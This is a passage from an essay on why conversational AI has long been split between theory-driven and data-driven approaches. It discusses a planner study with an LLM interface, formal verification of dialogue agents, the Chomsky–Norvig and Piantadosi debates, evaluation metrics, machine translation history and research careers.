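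The system uses one LLM to identify the type of question the user has asked and the goals it concerns, and another to turn the planner's answer into ordinary English. A third suggests questions, because people in a pilot study were often unsure what to ask. The planner determines what is possible, so an LLM cannot invent a plan, although it can misreport what the planner found.

Fouilhé and colleagues compared the LLM interface with a plainer interface to the same planner, in which people picked questions from a fixed list and got answers from templates. Each of 131 members of the public had 15 minutes to plan an afternoon with 19 possible activities and 224 separate conflicts. Activities were worth points, and the best possible plan was worth 27. People averaged 20.8 points with the LLM interface and 20.5 with the templates, and about one in seven in each group found the best plan. The difference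 in average points was far smaller than the variation between people, so the LLM had no measurable effect on the quality of the plans.

The LLM group did rate the explanations significantly more helpful, both for improving their plans and for making the task easier. They asked half as many questions, 11.4 against 22.8, but sent more queries to the planner, about 42 per person on average, because one question in plain English, such as whether any other activities would fit, could trigger many queries.

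People in the LLM group who asked more questions tended to do better, but there was no such link in the template group. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that conversational explanations build on one another. It may equally be that more motivated people both asked more questions and planned better, although we would then expect the same pattern in the template group. The LLM correctly classified 91 of the 100 questions that the researchers checked by hand. Most of its errors led to a needless request for clarification, which is annoying but safe.

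Everyone in the study had the planner, so the study measured what a better conversation adds to an explicit plan, not what an explicit plan adds to an LLM. An LLM of 2026 working alone might well have found a good plan for the afternoon, but it could not easily have given the same assurance for an answer like "You'd need to cancel the match". The planner had examined the combinations of goals, so if it found that dinner and the match could not both happen, that followed from the task description. Eva's explanations of its questions have the same kind of backing, but an LLM's explanation of its own choice does not unless something checks it.

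### What can be proved

The case that explicit structure makes systems more predictable is stronger than the case that it raises their average scores. Vivint, a Salesforce customer, added a fixed rule because its LLM sometimes failed to send a survey, not because it conversed badly. Some applications need a system to work every time, and for these the strongest argument for the theory-driven approach is that properties of its systems can be proved.

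A simple example is a slot-filling program that books tables. If it has slots for the date, time and number of guests, and each can be empty, filled or confirmed, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible states. Someone can list every state and every step the program can take from it, and check that the program makes a booking only when all three slots are confirmed. The program then can't book a table with an unconfirmed date, whatever the user says.

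Testing cannot give the same assurance about an LLM. Suppose a company tries an LLM agent in 1,000 conversations and it never breaks a certain rule. An agent that broke the rule in 0.3% of conversations would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all 1,000 without a failure:

> (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So the company can be fairly confident only that the true rate is below 0.3%. At a million conversations a month, that could mean up to 3,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resembled the real ones and that no customer was trying to make the agent break the rule.

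In *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, presented at AAMAS, the main conference on autonomous agents, Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026) argue that LLM agents need formal verification of their dialogue. Earlier agents kept explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, or moved between defined states, so researchers could prove that an agent took turns properly, followed the rules of a dialogue or stayed consistent. An LLM has no such explicit commitments to inspect. Even if it follows a protocol perfectly for a hundred turns, nothing guarantees that it will do so on the next. Nieves and colleagues think this makes it hard for LLM agents to meet the European Union's AI Act, which requires makers of high-risk systems to demonstrate robustness.

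They propose a separate checking program that either questions the LLM agent or follows its conversations with people. It translates each assertion into a logical rule, adds the rules of the dialogue and the properties that the agent must satisfy, and tests whether the whole collection contradicts itself:

> Σ_P ∪ Σ_D ∪ Σ_V ⊬ ⊥

Here Σ_P is the set of rules for the dialogue, Σ_D is what the agent has asserted, Σ_V is the set of required properties, and "⊬ ⊥" means that no contradiction follows from them. For example, an airline's agent might say early in a conversation that promotional tickets count as flexible, and later that flexible tickets are refundable. Each statement might pass unnoticed, but together they imply that promotional tickets are refundable. If the required properties rule that out, the checker finds a contradiction. The checker then has to work out whether the agent, the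 rules or the list of properties is at fault.

The proposal by Nieves and colleagues offers less than its title suggests. The version they describe in detail checks a conversation that has already happened, rather than proving something about every possible conversation. Such a proof would require a description of everything the LLM might say next, and the argument began because no such description was available. The method also needs a correct translation of the agent's English into logic, as Eva does. Nieves and colleagues call this translation an open problem, and they report no experiment. Companies already use LLM agents widely without such proofs.

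The older systems' guarantees also didn't cover speech recognition errors. A proof about the booking program covers only what it does with a confirmed date. If the recognizer turns a caller's "no" into "yes", the program will treat the wrong date as confirmed and book it, and every proved property will still hold. In the Pittsburgh trial, even the best system failed more than a quarter of its callers, though AT&T had written out its script in full.

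A modest version of the idea works now without a theory of what the LLM might say. If ordinary code makes the final decision on refunds, engineers can check that code exhaustively, as they would the booking program, and prove that no refund violates the policy, whatever the LLM does. The proof covers only what passes through the code, so the LLM can still tell a customer that a refund is coming when the code has refused it.

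## Why the division has lasted

In the 1970s, neither the theory-driven nor the performance-driven side had large dialogue corpora or fast computers. By late 2022, such corpora and computers were plentiful, and the best-known conversational system had no written model of its users. An explanation of the division has to cover both why it began and why it continued after these changes.

### Explaining and predicting

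Culy's notes on Wilks and Catizone's paper describe the split as a "tension between science and engineering". If that is right, the two groups have different goals, and each can succeed without showing that the other has failed.

The fullest exchange about these two aims concerned grammar rather than conversation. At a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary in 2011, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked Noam Chomsky about the growing use of statistics learned from very large amounts of data. According to the transcript in Language Log's *Keynote Panel*, Chomsky replied that some of this work succeeded only in a sense "novel in the history of science", that of "approximating unanalyzed data". He said that someone who filmed many bee swarms and analyzed the footage statistically could predict the next swarm better than bee scientists can, but that the scientists wouldn't care because they are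 not trying to predict swarms. He added that, with enough video of the leaves outside his window, one could make better predictions about them than any physics department.

Peter Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, agreed that engineering success is not the aim of science, but took it as evidence that a model has got something right. He had a strong case against Chomsky's famous 1957 claim that any statistical model would treat "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" alike because neither had ever occurred, although English speakers can tell that only the first is grammatical. Fernando Pereira trained a fairly simple statistical model on newspaper text, and it assigned the first sentence a probability 200,000 times higher than the second. Norvig got a ratio of about 10,000 with a cruder model trained on books published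 before 1955, which could not have contained Chomsky's example.

Chomsky was wrong about what statistical models can do, but Hao (2025) defends his broader point in *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*. On her reading, he was attacking the idea that people learn a language simply by storing the sentences they hear, with no account of how they get from those to new ones. Every language model contains some such account, so she thinks he and his critics largely agree.

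Norvig also offers a good illustration of what an explanation adds. When the US Supreme Court convenes, every justice shakes hands with every other. For n justices, the number of handshakes is

> h = n(n − 1)/2

which is 36 for nine justices. A table that lists the answer for every number from 0 to 9 is exactly as accurate, so nobody can prefer the formula for its accuracy. But if Congress added a tenth justice, the formula would give 45, and the table would give no answer. An LLM is better than the table, because it can handle sentences that nobody has written before. But nobody can read a formula off it either.

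Norvig doubts that a short formula can describe language. Chomsky's theory of the 1980s had a yes-or-no setting for whether a language lets speakers drop pronouns, as Spanish speakers do in "Tengo hambre" ("I'm hungry"). English is supposed to be set to "no", yet English speakers often say "Don't know". Norvig would choose a complicated model that fits what people say over a simple one that doesn't.

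Chomsky and Norvig were closer on method than their tone suggests. Norvig's quotation of Chomsky's answer is missing a middle section, which describes statistical work that Chomsky approved of. In 1955 Chomsky had suggested that children find the boundaries between words at the points where the next sound is hard to predict. Charles Yang later showed that in English this method finds syllables instead. It works much better if it also assumes that each word has one main stress. Norvig wanted probabilities to cover syntax, meaning and context as well as strings of words. They still disagreed about whether a very accurate model that nobody can interpret counts as an explanation of language.

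Chomsky's disagreement with Norvig only roughly matches the division in conversational AI. The Toronto researchers shared Chomsky's view that a theory should explain why an utterance makes sense, but they studied how people use language, and Chomsky had written in 1965 that observed use "surely cannot constitute the subject-matter of linguistics". Norvig's position is closer to that of Wilks and Catizone, who judged programs by how they performed with people.

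### LLMs as theories of language

After ChatGPT, some researchers argued that a good enough predictor is itself an explanation. Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, compares training a language model to a physicist's choice between two laws. Suppose the physicist doesn't know whether gravity weakens in proportion to distance or to distance squared. One equation can cover both possibilities:

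> F(r, α) = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r²

The physicist measures forces F at various distances r and finds the α that fits best. A value near 1 supports the first law and a value near 0 supports the second, so fitting α is a way of comparing the two. Piantadosi argues that training an LLM does the same over an enormous space of possible theories, and that the trained network is therefore a theory of language in a form that linguists find hard to read.

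The comparison is incomplete because the physicist wrote down both laws beforehand and knows what α means, whereas nobody knows in advance what an LLM's weights mean. Piantadosi grants that finding out is a research program of its own, and likens the field to medicine when doctors knew that lemons treated scurvy but not why. The weights may also not contain the theory, as with Vafa and colleagues' network, which predicted planetary orbits without having learned Newton's law.

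Chomsky said that LLMs had "achieved zero" for the understanding of language. He compared deep learning to a bulldozer, which is useful but tells us nothing about language. He also objected that a system able to learn anything explains nothing, and compared it to a physicist proposing the theory "Anything goes". Piantadosi replied that networks that could all learn anything in principle learn very differently in practice. A network that can look back at distant words predicts text much better than a simple three-layer network, so comparing them tells us something about what learning a language takes.

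Other critics compared LLMs with children. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, note that children learn to speak from several orders of magnitude less data. Piantadosi concedes that LLMs get at least a few thousand times more, but cites a finding that they learn most of their grammar and word meaning from 10 to 100 million words. The rest of the text seems to teach them other things, such as facts about the world. Katzir, in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, rejects Piantadosi's claim that LLMs are better theories of language than those of generative linguistics, the tradition Chomsky founded.

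The most complete rejection comes from Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), who call LLMs "useless for linguistics" in *Large language models are not about natural language*. They argue, among other things, that LLMs learn "impossible" languages as easily as real ones, while children cannot acquire them. The rules of these languages depend on the position of words in a sequence, not on how words group into phrases. In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues had trained models on English and on altered versions of it, and found that the models learned English more easily than any altered version. Bolhuis and colleagues answer that the hardest version had its words shuffled at random, so it wasn't a language, and that other studies found models learning backward English as well as normal English.

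Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who worked on the Kallini study, reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that a model need not fail at impossible languages to be informative, and they doubt that people always fail at them. Both sides cite a 2003 experiment in which people learned rules of real Italian and impossible variants. Bolhuis and colleagues cite it because the impossible rules inhibited a brain network involving Broca's area, while Futrell and Mahowald cite it because people learned the impossible rules about as quickly and accurately as the real ones. Both results can be true, but each side treats the one that fits its idea of what language is as decisive.

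Hao thinks such disputes can have no winner, because the two sides use different methods and disagree about what counts as evidence. That goes a little too far, since evidence did settle whether a statistical model could tell Chomsky's two sentences apart, and whether a program could learn to write grammatical English without a built-in grammar. But evidence alone can't settle whether such a program explains English, because that depends on what one wants explained.

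### What each side counts as success

An approach also survives more easily if its supporters can point to successes by their own standards. Cohen offered Eva as proof that a planner could handle difficult conversations, and Meena's developers reported average ratings. Anyone comparing the two approaches would have had to choose a test that favored one of them.

The US defense research agency, DARPA, set the evaluation method for much of the field. From the 1980s, it required the groups it funded to run their systems on the same data, and a government laboratory scored the results. The main score in speech recognition was the word error rate. In the early 1990s, DARPA extended the method to the Air Travel Information System (ATIS) task, in which people asked spoken questions about flights. Scorers compared each system's answer with the result of a correct search of a flight database.

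Scoring answers worked well in ATIS because a request for Monday's flights from Boston to Denver has a definite answer. But the organizers had recorded the questions in advance, so nothing a system said could change what the user asked next. As in the Pittsburgh trial, a program had little chance to earn points for noticing an unstated need. The task mostly rewarded turning one sentence into one database search, which doesn't require a model of the speaker's plans. Wilks and Catizone list ATIS alongside PARRY and CONVERSE under pattern matching. In DARPA's later Communicator project, people telephoned the systems and held real conversations with them.

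Shared scores made it hard to exaggerate and let researchers find out quickly which ideas worked, but they also steered effort toward what the scorers could count. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2023) describes the same effect in machine translation. BLEU, the standard score in that field, counts the short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Researchers trained systems directly to raise it, and some suspected early on that it favored systems that built translations from stored phrases.

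Theorists' tests can be just as partial. Murphy and colleagues told leading LLMs to suppose that "glart" can refer to a group of aliens or to the act of pleasing, then asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, who admit they picked the oddest example, write that even as professional linguists they aren't sure how to answer. When they tried newer models, Claude gave the intended answer and added that the answer might change if the verb did not work like English "please".

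Even testing a language model's grammar takes some care, because a sentence's probability depends on more than grammar. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, report that GPT-2, an early LLM, gave "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical sentence was about 64 times more probable because its words are more common. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ in a single word, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is".

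By the time Piantadosi wrote, a version of GPT-2 had scored nearly 90% on a standard collection of grammatical tests. He complains that supporters of Chomsky's recent theories have apparently not tested those theories on the same collection. Hao suggests that the two sides talk past each other here partly because generative linguists usually ask whether a sentence is well formed, while a language model can only rank one sentence above another.

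### The machine translation comparison

In 1999, Wilks and Catizone thought conversational AI was in a similar position to machine translation fifteen years earlier. At that time, one large hand-built translation program, SYSTRAN, worked, while many theoretical systems were praised in print but did not work. By their account, this division began to break down when IBM's statistical system arrived around 1990, so they had high hopes for dialogue corpora.

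Learning from data eventually prevailed almost completely in translation. In 2005 Franz Och of Google gave a keynote talk with a chart in which translation quality rose steadily with the amount of training text, up to more than a trillion words. According to Saphra and colleagues, one of whom was in the room, established academics panicked about their grant applications and PhD students about their dissertations. Researchers spent the following decade trying to add syntax and meaning to statistical translation systems, but none of that work left a lasting invention. Google's statistical translator was still a table of phrases when the company replaced it with a neural network in 2016.

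ChatGPT fulfilled part of Wilks and Catizone's hope. A system that learned mainly from recorded text now talks better than anything built by hand, as happened in translation. But they had also wanted an "empirical pragmatics", a theory of how people use language, derived from data. They expected a program to learn how to turn each sentence into a set of possible speech acts, and regretted that so few dialogue corpora had speech acts marked. ChatGPT's makers skipped that step, so their system performs well without providing the theory Wilks and Catizone wanted.

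Corpora weren't quite enough for good conversational performance either. The psychologist Gary Lupyan observes in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) that LLMs trained only to predict text make "lousy conversationalists", and that the public ignored GPT-3 but loved the further-trained version released as ChatGPT. A translation corpus, such as the parliamentary proceedings IBM used, contains correct translations, but a recorded conversation contains only what somebody happened to reply, which may have been rude, dull or mistaken.

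People also want different things from translation and conversation. A translation program has done its job when the text is right, and hardly anyone objects that it had no intention of translating. Cohen did object to chatbots because they lack intentions, and fluent replies don't resolve that objection.

### Companies, conferences and careers

Wilks and Catizone also blamed a "huge gulf" between practitioners, often in companies, and the researchers whose papers filled the conferences. In April 2025 Quanta Magazine published an oral history based on interviews with 19 language researchers, several of whom described much the same gulf. Sam Bowman, by then at Anthropic, recalled that the industry groups that first scaled up language models had never been close to academic researchers, who saw them as outsiders. The two groups hardly talked, so they came to understand the field differently.

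Closed models widened the division. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 without its code and charged for access, and for a while academics disapproved of papers that were mainly about it. Anna Rogers, of the IT University of Copenhagen, called such work "product testing for free". Others argued that researchers had to study the best systems available, whoever owned them. Tal Linzen raised the further problem that some people in the scientific discussion have a stake in a company worth billions.

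Careers were also at risk. Christopher Callison-Burch, of the University of Pennsylvania, tried GPT-3 on his students' dissertation topics and thought he could reproduce five years of work in a month. Liam Dugan, then a PhD student, said that anyone who wanted their research to last more than two or three years practically had to take a side, because their side determined how they looked at problems. Students who choose an approach for that reason will probably teach it to their own students.

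The interviews also show that researchers could accept the results without accepting the approach. Christopher Potts, of Stanford, tried to prove with logic questions that GPT-3 was a "party trick", but had to tell his group that it was much more. Ray Mooney, of the University of Texas at Austin, still doesn't consider the transformer, the type of network used in LLMs, the right model of how to process language. But he said he hadn't realized that training "that very conceptually wrong model" on a lot of data could do amazing things.

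In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, the language research community surveyed itself on 30 controversial propositions. Respondents were divided on whether explicit linguistic structure would be necessary to solve some important practical problems (half agreed) and whether a language model could in some sense understand language (51% agreed). They guessed that 47% would agree that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 AI researchers that asked instead whether scaling up current approaches would produce AI with general human-level ability, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Both surveys predate the advances of 2026, and opinion may have changed since.

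Money affects which ideas get attention. Norvig counted revenue as one measure of success, and estimated that statistical approaches to language earn several trillion dollars a year and Chomsky's well under a billion. Hao notes that OpenAI had shown what its models could write in 2019, yet Piantadosi declared Chomsky's approach refuted only in 2023, after ChatGPT's commercial success. But the models had also improved a lot by then. Yejin Choi, of Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that GPT-2's common-sense knowledge was "near zero" and GPT-3's about two-thirds good. Piantadosi therefore had better evidence in 2023 as well as a larger audience.

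### Swings of fashion

Kenneth Church, a computational linguist who had helped to revive statistical methods, argued in 2011 that the field swings between the two camps about every twenty years. By his account, counting words was in fashion in the 1950s, rules and reasoning in the 1970s, and statistics again in the 1990s. He thought the last swing had gone too far. He and his colleagues had turned to statistics as a practical way to make progress on simple problems, and he worried that students who learned only statistics would be unprepared once those problems ran out.

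The earlier swings did happen. Norvig worked on logical rules for about 14 years before he switched to probabilities, and he saw everyone around him do the same and nobody do the reverse. Church's pattern implied that rules would return in the 2010s, but neural networks took the field further from them. Companies that now add fixed rules to an LLM, as Salesforce has done, still rely on the LLM for conversation.

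Saphra and colleagues offer a more convincing explanation of the changes. Some researchers used neural networks in translation as early as 2006, but the idea attracted little interest until almost a decade later, when graphics processors had made large networks practical to train. An approach can therefore lose for years and then win because the hardware has changed, so researchers on the losing side have a sensible reason to continue. In translation, however, neural networks came back and methods based on explicit syntax did not.

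Saphra and colleagues use the history of machine translation to reassure academics who cannot afford to train the largest models. Google and other companies led in translation into English for several years, until a university group with modest hardware beat them in 2013. The companies lost their lead because computing got cheaper faster than they could profitably enlarge their systems. Catching up may be harder this time, since Saphra and colleagues report that the computation used for LLMs has been doubling in less than a year, much faster than computing power itself.

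### Which causes matter most

PARRY and the Toronto clerk were both university projects of the 1970s. Neither had a commercial market or a large corpus, yet their builders already disagreed about what a conversational program should be. Money and data therefore can't have started the division, though they did determine which side was ahead. Closed models gave the two sides something new to argue about. Swings in fashion may explain when each side grew, but not why there were two.

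Comparing conversational AI with machine translation helps separate the remaining causes. Machine translation had money, corpora and shared scores, and its developers largely stopped arguing about method. They also agreed on what a translator was for. DARPA had a shared score for requests about flights, but agreement on that task did not spread to conversation in general. The division has therefore probably lasted mainly because the two sides have different aims, and secondly because they use separate tests, which let each side go on succeeding by its own standard.

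The difference in aims led to conflict because researchers on language and conversation shared conferences, grants and students, and for a long time many of them expected one method to serve both aims. Futrell and Mahowald mention the view that neural networks are no more relevant to linguistics than submarines are to someone who studies fish, but fish biologists and submarine engineers also have different aims and do not quarrel. Futrell and Mahowald illustrate the expectation of a shared method with two invented friends at lunch in 1968. Norm studies the structure of language, Claudette wants to build a machine that talks, and both assume that his theories will help her. That assumption made each failure of a hand-built system look like a failure of the theory behind it, and later made ChatGPT look like a refutation of such theories.
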